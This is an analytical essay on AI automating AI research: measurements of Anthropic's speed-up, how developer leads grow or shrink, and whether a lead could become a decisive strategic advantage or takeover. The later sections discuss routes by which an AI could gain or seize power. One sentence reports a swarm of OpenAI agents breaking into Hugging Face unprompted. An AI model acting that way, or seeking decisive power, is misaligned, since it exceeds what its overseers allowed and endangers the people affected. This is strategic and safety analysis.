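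The results of Anthropic's staff polls are also not strictly comparable with one another, because the polls covered different groups. In November 2025, heavy users of a new Claude model reported a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x, according to the LessWrong user wunan. The average was about 4x for Mythos Preview the following spring. It was about 6x for Mythos 5 and, a few months later in October, about 12x for the best internal model. The increase probably reflects real progress.

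The spring poll was conducted informally on Slack, where 130 volunteers chose from a list of answers. It gave a speed-up of 1.25 as an example, which could have influenced their answers. METR regards the October polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering and a personal gain differs from a gain for the company.

METR (2026) had been just as critical in May, when Anthropic used a survey to support the opposite kind of claim, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion but thought the survey provided little support for it because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

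It is unclear what "12 times as productive" means. A researcher who gets twelve charts in the time one used to take is not 12 times as productive if only two of them are useful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets a demanding standard for the earlier figure of 4. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it in exchange for employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered a fourfold gain very unlikely by this standard.

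### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even an accurate measure of productivity would not directly show how much faster a whole company is progressing, because people are only one input. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra starts from a doubling of progress and works out how much labour would have to speed up to produce it. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the Anthropic project and had not seen the full report.

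The first step concerns training compute. Models improve through better software and through larger training runs. Let s be the growth rate of the software contribution and c that of compute, so total growth is s + c. If c stays the same and total growth doubles, software must now grow at

2(s + c) − c = 2s + c,

which is 2 + c/s times the old rate. If software and compute used to contribute equally, software progress has to be 3 times as fast. If software contributed twice as much as compute, it has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of about 2 to 3, partly because AI may not have caused the whole doubling.

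The second step accounts for experiment compute. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so software progress rises with the square root of labour when the supply of experiments is fixed. Progress 2 to 3 times as fast then requires labour 4 to 9 times as productive. Finally, faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so sustaining the pace takes more and more help from AI. Cotra's final, very uncertain estimate is about 10.

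This is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, as Cotra points out. But the agreement depends on assumptions about how much a labour speed-up raises overall progress. Greenblatt estimated that a labour speed-up of 4 would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic estimated in the spring that doubling progress would require a gain of about 40, roughly ten times what staff then reported. The table compares the three views, assuming that progress rises as a fixed power of labour speed-up.

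| Estimate | Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Progress if labour is 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 5.6 | 2.7 times |
| Cotra | 10 | 2.1 times |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | 40 | 1.6 times |

Even a perfectly reliable poll would therefore leave the speed-up anywhere between 1.6 and 2.7, a range almost as wide as the interval around METR's benchmark estimate. The range is wide because it is unclear how much experiments limit research, a question Whitfill and Wu could not settle with data on wages and chip prices.

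### What the developers measure themselves

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" while people supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which is a reason to be cautious about these figures.

Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated this trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. But the data cover only six months, and the remaining three quarters of the tasks may be harder to automate than the first quarter.

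The index doesn't measure speed. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). A larger speed-up would have to come from help with the work that people still lead, which fits METR's finding that AI mostly assists.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's internal test of self-improvement measures a model's skills, not how fast the company's research is moving.

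OpenAI has also published monthly data on how often its AI succeeds at real internal tasks of different lengths. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for its Gemini Argon model, but it covers only one period. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

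These tasks are far shorter than benchmarks suggest. Naam finds that an estimate based on METR's tests of software tasks is 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Some of the gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs, while an expert who knows the code might be up to ten times as fast. If the company data reflect experts' times and the full factor of ten applies, the gaps shrink to factors of about 3 and 4.

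Naam adds that the length of task OpenAI's models could reliably complete grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. This is good evidence that AI cannot yet run long research projects alone, but weaker evidence against METR's estimate, because researchers can save a lot of time by giving AI many short tasks. Growth may also look slower than it was if staff gave better models harder and vaguer work.

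Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has since released a record of its base models' perplexity over time and suggested perplexity as another measure of progress across the industry. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it doesn't depend on a set of test questions that models eventually master. But it doesn't capture gains from the later training that turns a base model into a capable agent.

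### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as an early warning. According to Cotra, under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Rodriguez says that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

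In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2x, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

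In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra believes that Anthropic has now crossed it. She reports that in early November the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

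The benchmark estimate can't show whether the speed-up has reached the threshold of 2, because its interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic would need far more data to distinguish a speed-up of 1.9 from one of 2.1, and newer models would have changed the answer by the time it had the data. The policy partly allows for this by counting expected progress as well as observed progress, so Anthropic can decide that it has reached the threshold before the measurements are conclusive.

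## Would automating AI research widen a developer's lead?

Automating AI research will probably widen the leading developer's lead in capability, but its lead in time could grow, stay the same or shrink. That depends on whether rivals automate their own research and how quickly they can copy what the leader finds. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled isn't enough to tell which will happen, because it mainly compares the company's pace with its own earlier pace.

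### A rival four months behind

Suppose two developers progress at the same pace, with one four months behind the other. The leader then automates much of its research and doubles its pace. If one unit is the progress either developer used to make in a month, the leader has advanced 24 units after a year.

A rival that stays at the old pace began 4 units behind the leader and has gained 12, so it is now 8 units above the leader's starting level. The gap has grown from 4 units to 16, and the rival needs another 16 months to reach the leader's current level.

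A rival that follows the same path four months later does much better. It spends four months at the old pace and eight at the new one, which brings it to 16 units. It is still four months behind, but the leader now makes twice as much progress in four months, so the gap in capability has doubled to 8 units. If the rival can also copy the leader's advances, the gap can shrink.

| What the rival does | Rival's level after a year | Gap in capability | Time to reach the leader's current level |
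|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the old pace | 8 | 16 units | 16 months |
| Follows the same path four months later | 16 | 8 units | 4 months |
| Copies every advance after two months | 20 | 4 units | 2 months |
| Copies every advance after one month | 22 | 2 units | 1 month |

If a rival repeats the leader's path after a fixed delay, the capability gap equals the leader's pace times the delay. When the pace doubles, the rival has to halve its delay to keep the gap from growing. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a four-month lead equaled 5 points at the company's old rate of progress and equals almost 10 at the new one.

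A ceiling on progress would make the lead temporary. If better algorithms could take the leader only 12 units above its starting point, it would get there in six months. A rival still progressing at the old pace would then be 10 units behind, but it would reach the same ceiling ten months later.

Published estimates of a lag usually measure how long ago the leader had what the rival has now, which can hide a growing lead. After a year, the rival that stayed at the old pace has a measured lag of 8 months, but it will need 16 months to reach the leader's current level. In the first four months, the measured lag doesn't change, because the rival is still matching models from before the leader sped up.

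### Can one developer outrun the rest?

The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that one project could pull far ahead of all others. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that intelligence depends on many tools, most of them fairly specialised, and that industry has progressed through "lots of little things". One team is unlikely to find most of these improvements. It also has a reason to sell the ones it finds, because the income pays for its next project, and buyers can then build on them. A team that keeps everything to itself gives up that income and may fall behind those that trade.

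Notes from Open Philanthropy (2016) add that an innovation usually helps a firm within its own industry. Google's software gave it a large advantage over its direct competitors but a small one compared with the whole economy. Hanson expects advances in AI to be similarly narrow.

The first part of Hanson's argument has held up well. Most of the component searches with documented results in production brought small gains, and much of the work at AI companies consists of collecting such gains. Hanson also suggested testing whether citations are more concentrated in a few papers in AI than in other fields, and he expected that they would not be. This test has become less useful because citations can't measure work that companies keep secret.

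The comparison with Google's software is less convincing now. A better general-purpose model can help with programming, mathematics and chip design, so its advantage extends to many industries. Hanson was also arguing against the idea that a small project could overtake the world within weeks. The leading developers are no longer small, and they could build a lead over years.

In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a project could widen its lead without producing more ideas than the rest of the world combined. In his simple model, each project can publish its ideas or keep them, everyone can use the published ones, and a project progresses in proportion to the number of ideas it can use. The project with the largest private stock can therefore use more ideas than anyone else, even if it found only a small share of the total. It progresses fastest and adds to its stock fastest,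 so its lead seems to grow.

Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares two projects that keep all their ideas private to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the ideas are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The leader gains a little distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks dramatically.

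In a hypothetical example, 9 public ideas reach both the leading developer and its rival each month. The leader also finds 1 idea that it keeps private, and the rival finds none of its own. If the leader is 36 ideas ahead, the rival needs four months to reach the leader's current level.

Now suppose that all research becomes ten times as fast. After a year, the leader has added 120 private ideas and is 156 ahead. But the rival now gains 90 public ideas a month, so it needs only

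156 / 90 ≈ 1.7 months

to reach the leader's current level. The lead has more than quadrupled in ideas and fallen by more than half in time.

The result is very different if only the leader's private research becomes ten times as fast. The leader is again 156 ideas ahead after a year, but the rival still gains only 9 a month, so its delay grows from four months to over 17. The leader's total pace rises from 10 ideas a month to 19, which is close to the doubling that METR estimated for Anthropic. Doubling a developer's pace can therefore widen its lead rapidly if the methods behind the speedup stay inside the company.

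The leader's own share of research also matters. Kokotajlo thinks a single company might come to do 30% of the relevant research. If all research became ten times as fast and the leader kept that 30% secret, the same calculation gives a delay of 5.5 months after a year. The break-even point is a share of about 23%. These estimates overstate the leader's advantage, because a real rival would find ideas of its own.

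### Better tools and more chips

AI models could increase the leader's share because the leader can keep these research tools to itself. Drexler expects automation to increase the advantage of private tools, integrated systems and large corporate resources. If private tools improve quickly and drive the acceleration, wide gaps could open between competing groups.

Drexler finds it hard to imagine that one system would contain more AI capability than the rest of the world. A developer can still be well ahead of each rival while having less capability than all of them combined. In his account, automated research can be concentrated in one organisation or spread over many without changing how the research tasks fit together. Concentration might make central control easier, while dividing complementary abilities between organisations could make them depend on one another and be more open about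 their work.

The value of a private tool depends on what rivals can build or buy. For example, NVIDIA's engineers used a commercial Claude model for their attention search. A developer that sells its best model shares part of its research advantage with customers, so it may want to sell a weaker version, as Anthropic reportedly did with Fable 5. Companies can therefore earn money from AI while keeping some improvements private, which weakens Hanson's argument that secrecy is too expensive.

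Anthropic seems to expect this kind of research to determine its position against its rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of the company's prospectus for its stock market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. He says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

A better model can bring in revenue to pay for more computing power for research. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years and SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029. The SpaceXAI agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Three months at that price would take more than half of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz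 gives for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic doesn't have to pay for everything from revenue, because it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion.

This feedback between revenue and research has limits. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Anthropic has committed to spending at least $417 billion on chips and servers, almost 13 years of sales at the pace of early 2026. It has to pay even if its models fall behind. Over 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so a lead can bring in a lot of money, but the company has to renew it constantly. The money also helps rivals such as Google, which makes competing models and is one of Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers.

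Rivals can also use extra chips to make up for older algorithms. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. It implies that a developer's algorithms become about four times as efficient each year. A four-month lead in algorithms is then worth

4^(4/12) ≈ 1.6 times

as much computing power. Doubling the pace means a 16-fold gain each year, so the same four months are worth 16^(4/12), or about 2.5 times the computing power. A rival that stayed at the old pace would be 16 units behind after a year and would need about 6.3 times as many chips as the leader. A well-funded company could make up for a factor of 1.6, but 6.3 would be very difficult. The calculation assumes that better algorithms and more computing are interchangeable, which is only partly true.

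Automation may also less than double the speed of algorithmic progress. Ball thinks it unlikely that ten times as many researchers would produce ten times the yearly gain. He thinks automated research could raise the gain from 4-fold to 8-fold, or only to 4.8-fold, which would make progress 1.5 or 1.13 times as fast. After a year, even a rival that never automated would then be 10 or 5.6 units behind instead of 16.

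### How advances spread

A leader can lose part of its advantage when it publishes, loses staff or sells its product. Rivals can also steal its work or discover the same ideas. They gain much more from some of these than from others.

Publication spreads an idea fastest because rivals receive a description and sometimes the code. NVIDIA's agent could read the source code of FlashAttention-4 before searching for something faster. Using a published method still takes skill, as Fable 5's failure to reproduce SDPO showed. Companies can also publish a general method and withhold the settings, data and failed experiments that made it work.

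Employees who change companies take some of that missing knowledge with them, including which ideas failed. Ball says AI companies routinely offer leading researchers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Automation may reduce what any one person knows about a project, since agents will do more of the work. But someone who knows which methods worked could still save a rival a lot of computing power.

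Selling access to a model gives competitors another way to catch up, because they can train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. The new models can pick up skills this way, but the answers don't reveal the training code, kernels or chip designs behind the original. A developer can also keep its best model for internal research, so distilling its commercial products can reproduce only the skills of the models it has released.

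Theft can transfer unreleased work. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns of attacks by states and insiders. Someone could get a job there under a false identity, or outsiders could pressure an employee. But stolen secrets don't always bring quick results. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States.

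Stolen model weights could help a thief much sooner than a stolen weapon design, because the thief can run the model as soon as it has suitable chips. Automating AI research makes the theft more valuable, because the thief can also use the model to develop better ones. A thief with fewer chips than the original developer will progress more slowly and fall behind again.

Finally, rivals can discover the same improvements themselves, and automation should make that easier too. NVIDIA's attention search took a week, so a secret kernel of that kind would not give its owner a lasting lead over a company with similar models and a good evaluator. When one company's AI can find an improvement with little compute, other companies' AI often can too. A training method that takes many large experiments to discover would be much harder to reproduce.

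Some advances may still take a long time to spread. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic got the full benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI, even though OpenAI had shown that reasoning models were possible. A model on the market shows rivals that an approach can work, but they still have to find out how to make it work at their own scale.

### The gaps in 2026

Current public data show narrow leads. Hürriyet Daily News cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models, which anyone can download and modify, are on average about four months behind closed ones. If the pace of progress doubled and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would equal about eight months of progress at the old pace.

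The estimate is hard to reconcile with only closed developers having sped up. If they had all doubled their pace in October 2025, while open developers started four months behind and kept their old pace, the measured lag would have been about eight months a year later. It seems more likely that open developers have also sped up, copied enough to keep up, or both. However, a recent change may not show up in an average, and METR's finding of a doubling covers just one closed developer.

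No paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed ahead of the others for long. This is good evidence that no company has a large and lasting lead in publicly released models. But a change of leader doesn't necessarily mean that one company has overtaken another in research. If two equally advanced companies each release a model every four months, with two months between their launches, the leader changes every two months.

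Anthropic's record shows that faster research does not necessarily widen a developer's lead. Although its research was moving at roughly twice its old pace, the company struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, partly because users disliked several of its models. It may have been catching up before then, and rivals may have sped up too. METR's estimate also relies on test scores, which are not the same as usefulness to customers.

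Customer spending offers some evidence that differences between models still matter. In August 2026, open models processed more than half of the text that passed through Vercel, a platform for software developers, up from 13% in April. But Anthropic received almost two-thirds of the spending on the platform, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Customers seem willing to pay for the best model on some tasks and use a cheaper one for the rest. For instance, Moonshot's open Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

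Competition quickly lowers the price of older AI capabilities. The price of processing a given amount of text at the same performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026. A developer therefore needs to stay ahead to keep charging high prices, even if demand for AI continues to grow.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow" and that its safety measures could slow its gains compared with competitors that don't adopt them. These risks are plausible, but they aren't forecasts. Companies preparing to sell shares commonly list a very wide range of risks, as CBS News notes. The data on prices and open models are better evidence that leads are short.

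### The models that outsiders can't see

Public models may understate the leader's advantage because the company already uses its newest models internally, like the unreleased ones in METR's analysis. Ball thinks most people might not notice even a dramatic acceleration at first.

The size of the error depends on how long each developer waits before release. If both release models of equal ability,

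internal lead = public lag + leader's delay − rival's delay.

Suppose an open model that matches a closed one is released four months after it. If the closed developer waited four months before releasing its model and the open developer waited one, the closed developer's internal lead is seven months. If both waited the same time, the lead is four months. A leader that delays releases for safety reasons can therefore look closer to its rivals than it is. Safety measures that slow the research itself, however, do reduce its lead.

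Test scores can be similarly misleading if a rival has tuned its model to well-known benchmarks or trained it on the leader's answers to similar questions. The rival can then match the leader's score without matching the leader's ability to do new research, which matters most for a future lead. METR could not have measured that gap through its access to Anthropic's unreleased models, because the comparison also requires the unreleased models of Anthropic's rivals.

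## Would a large lead become a lasting strategic advantage?

A large technical lead gives lasting control only if its holder can turn it into military or economic power, is willing to use that power, and can stop rivals from catching up. Any of these conditions might not be met. The leading AI developers are also companies with no armies of their own, and they depend on governments that have them.

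### Bostrom's argument

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether a single AI project could end up dictating the future. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises his chapter on the question. The argument has four main steps:

1. One project gets far ahead. Leading projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in less time than that, the leader can finish before its rivals are close.
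2. The project turns its lead into decisive capabilities, such as hacking, strategic planning or weapons research.
3. It uses them. Bostrom thought that a superintelligent AI would be more likely to do this than a human group.
4. It stops rivals from catching up and becomes a "singleton", a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major coordination problems.

Replying to Grace's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that new technologies usually spread around the world, or at most stay within one country or wartime coalition. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology makes up for the group's size. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

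The leading developers are much larger now. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about $67 billion a year. A company of that size could reach the same output with a 150-fold increase in productivity, which is still enormous but much less far-fetched than the increase Christiano considered unlikely.

### From capability to power

Suppose a developer does get years ahead. Drexler distinguishes between "supercapabilities", which are enormous by today's standards, and "superpowers", which are enormous compared with everyone else's at the time. A system that could break into any computer now in use would have a supercapability, but it would have a superpower only if nobody else had equally good systems to defend their computers.

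Bostrom defined superpowers in this relative way, so at most one agent can have a particular superpower at a time. Drexler accepts that automated AI research could open a gap large enough for a decisive advantage, and objects only to treating that outcome as automatic. Grace adds that if copies of one AI worked for many owners, they could together outperform all of humanity without anyone dominating.

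Turning a discovery into military power also takes time. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), gives a hypothetical example in which AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times as fast from 2030. The field would make a century of progress in the following decade, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines entered service. Missile submarines deter a nuclear attack because they are hard to find, so a country that could find them all might be able to attack without fear of retaliation from the sea.

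But a country that designed a better sensor for finding submarines would still have to manufacture it, deploy it across the oceans and prepare its forces to act on the data. A rival could use that time to build decoys or rely more on missiles based elsewhere. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it.

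Better planning requires less new equipment. Suppose one side can reliably think 12 decisions ahead and the other only 8. Only the first side can see that a tempting move will turn out badly at the tenth decision. Pruet and colleagues argue that such an advantage can appear abruptly, because a small improvement in planning may be enough for a side to see past the depth at which many traps work. Planning still depends on good information about the opponent, which more computing can't always supply.

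Readers of Grace's post debated whether the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires show how a small group can use better technology to take control. A few hundred soldiers defeated states of millions, but epidemics and many local allies helped them. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, for example by advising one side in a war. This is a plausible route to power, but governments already know about AI and can prepare, whereas the Aztecs and Incas had no warning of the Spanish.

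### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Yet it couldn't stop the Soviet Union from imposing communist governments on Eastern Europe, blockading West Berlin or building its own bomb. It also failed to persuade the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear technology. The Soviet Union refused partly because its opponents could outvote it at the United Nations.

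One reader of Grace's post thought the United States could have used its nuclear monopoly to dominate the world by bombing Soviet cities and building more bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The second view is more convincing because the United States had only a few bombs in the first year.

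In an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz notes that the United States chose not to attack Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s, when each was a weaker nuclear power or about to become one. He considers this evidence that the country would not attack China to protect a lead in AI. He also points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but failed to get the political result it wanted.

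This record is weaker evidence of how leaders who face fewer constraints would act, such as a group that has seized power in a coup, and weaker still for an AI system acting on its own. Most governments would reject a plan that was equally likely to end in world domination or destruction, but an AI that was indifferent to risk might accept it.

The nuclear comparison fails in other ways. An atomic bomb did not help anyone design the next one, while a lead in AI research can help the leader get further ahead. The leader can also use AI to pressure a rival without killing anyone, such as by disabling its computer networks or withholding valuable services.

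Domination would be harder in one respect for an AI leader than for the United States in 1945, when the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons. China and Russia now have them, so the leader would have to neutralise those weapons or gain control without provoking their use.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country that leads in AI could avoid provoking a war by seeking dominance through economic growth. Tom Davidson asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether such a country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative.

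Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same shares of the total. Davidson expects growth to accelerate once AI and robots can do all work, because a country can then use its output to build more workers. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect a large acceleration. In his simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output Y, so

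Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. Take a leader with 60% of world output and a bloc of all other countries with 40%, with no trade or copying between them. If the leader starts by growing at 6% a year and the others at 4%, k is 0.001.

| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
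| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula reaches infinity shortly afterwards, but the leader doesn't need infinite growth to become dominant.

But the country must start with more than half of world output. The United States has about 25%, so other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson thinks AI might raise the American share above half before that happens, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from 25% to 73%.

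No country is self-sufficient. To produce chips alone, the United States would have to recreate the work of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines. Davidson considers a case in which a sudden stop to trade cuts everyone's output to a third. He thinks a leading country might accept a temporary loss, or separate from its trading partners gradually.

He finds copying the most convincing objection. American companies would want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American system might tell German workers how to build better robots in a German factory, which would then build more robots there. The German government could tax the output, and German engineers could study the machines. The United States would have to block profitable sales by its own companies to prevent this.

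A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that automated research would make secrets much easier to keep, because rivals can't recruit people as spies if no humans know the sensitive details. The commenter also thinks even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo. But secrecy in the laboratory wouldn't stop customers from taking a robot apart. And if software progress slowed while robots and factories were still multiplying, other countries could get equally good AI in time to catch up.

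Even overwhelming economic dominance might not last. Once the leader approached the limits of technology, its growth would slow and others could catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country with 90% of world output might claim a similar share of the solar system before anyone else could get there. This is the most speculative part of his argument, but it matters because the leader would need to control something scarce to keep its advantage after others caught up technologically.

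### A company, a state or a coalition

The number of people who build an AI system matters less than who controls it. A few hundred researchers could build a system, and their company's managers, their government or an alliance of governments could then take control of it.

| Who has the lead? | Main strengths | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| A company | Direct control of its models; unified management | No army; its government can regulate it or seize its assets |
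| A state | Armed forces, taxes and export controls | Its own companies spread the technology; it may be too small to do without trade |
| A coalition | More of the world's output and chip suppliers | Members may disagree, leave or leak secrets |

Davidson thinks it unlikely, though surprisingly plausible, that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on advanced AI, and would then have to build more physical capital than everyone else has, about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and its machines could reproduce themselves every month, doubling its capital each time, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If each doubling took a year, as Davidson estimates it would soon after AI can do all human work, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after the same nine months. He has since said that faster doubling is more plausible if a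 software intelligence explosion comes first.

The government would notice a company building on that scale and would have strong reasons to intervene. Christiano thought the state would be more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than the company would be to take everyone else's. A state also has to be able to use the computing power on its territory, most of which belongs to companies. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how long a government would need to redirect that computing power in an emergency.

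A coalition starts from a better economic position. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, and they have begun to restrict exports of AI chips. But if 51 of 100 equal partners can exclude the other 49, then 26 of the remaining 51 can later exclude the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could reduce partners' fear of being excluded later. Secrets can also leak from more places in a coalition, and its members may disagree about how to use their power.

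### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals may not wait to find out whether a lead is decisive. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a form of deterrence modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to achieve AI dominance alone, its rivals sabotage the project. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try.

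A simple calculation shows when a lagging state would benefit from sabotage. Let D be its loss if the leader becomes dominant, p the chance of this if it waits, s the chance that sabotage prevents it, and W the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile if

s · p · D > W.

Suppose that p is 0.8, s is 0.5 and W is 30. If D, the lagging state's loss from dominance, is 100, sabotage avoids an expected loss of 40, which is more than W, so sabotage is worthwhile. If AI's benefits arrive gradually and D is only 20, sabotage avoids an expected loss of 8, so the state should wait. Pruet and colleagues also conclude, without using numbers, that abrupt gains give the weaker side a stronger reason to attack, and that it is less likely to attack if it believes it still has time to respond.

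Deterrence therefore depends on what each side can see. The leader's most important progress may happen inside a data centre, with few outward signs. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and was still unsure how to interpret much of it, and a foreign government would probably know less. It might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The leader could also protect itself by spreading its work over many sites, but a rival that noticed would have a reason to attack before the work was dispersed.

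Mateusz doubts that sabotage by hacking would be easy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, took years to prepare and required detailed knowledge of the target. China has more and better-trained technical staff than Iran had, and would guard its AI programme closely. He also expects AI to have trouble with the intelligence work behind such an attack.

This last doubt has been weaker since the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months more capable agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Still, disrupting many ordinary companies is easier than disabling one heavily guarded laboratory. Even successful sabotage might only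 delay the project, because its developers could keep copies of their code elsewhere.

The belief that AI brings decisive power can be dangerous even if it is false. Mateusz cites *The Manhattan Trap*, in which Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual case for racing is self-defeating. If the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and all states know this, its rivals have a strong reason to strike first. If the advantage is smaller, the race could leave two hostile, heavily armed powers in a stand-off like the Cold War.

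### Preparing defences

Drexler argues that a world with good enough defences could coexist even with hostile superintelligent systems. Under his proposal, AI systems would compete to design attacks and defences, and security services would deploy the best defences in advance. Surveillance would track who could pose a physical threat, and the services would block attacks before they succeeded.

The design competition would deliberately favour the attackers. For example, a simulation could give them better technology than anyone is likely to have, and the planners would work out how many more resources the defenders needed to win by a wide margin. In computer security, Drexler points to seL4, an operating-system core with mathematical proofs of its security properties. If defences like these existed everywhere, an AI would not gain a superpower just by being very intelligent.

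Reaching that point would be difficult, because the defences need factories and time too, and Drexler's argument assumes that the defenders can prepare without opposition. Rivals would also have to trust whoever ran the surveillance and security. If one country controlled a worldwide system that could block any attack, others might regard that system as a decisive advantage. Drexler says these services should be impartial, but acknowledges that his sketch leaves the political questions open.

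In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that states would have good reasons to cooperate. They can't be confident of winning an AI race, because they don't know what rivals have developed in secret or how a conflict between AI systems would go. They would also have less to gain from winning if AI could make everyone vastly richer.

To see how strong this second reason is, suppose that two states each have half of today's resources and that AI could multiply the total by 1,000. If they share the gains equally, each gets 1,000 times what it has now. A state that wins the race and takes 90% gets 1,800 times as much, while the loser, let us say, stays where it is. If every doubling of resources is equally valuable to a state, it should race only if its chance of winning is above

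ln 1,000 / ln 1,800 ≈ 92%.

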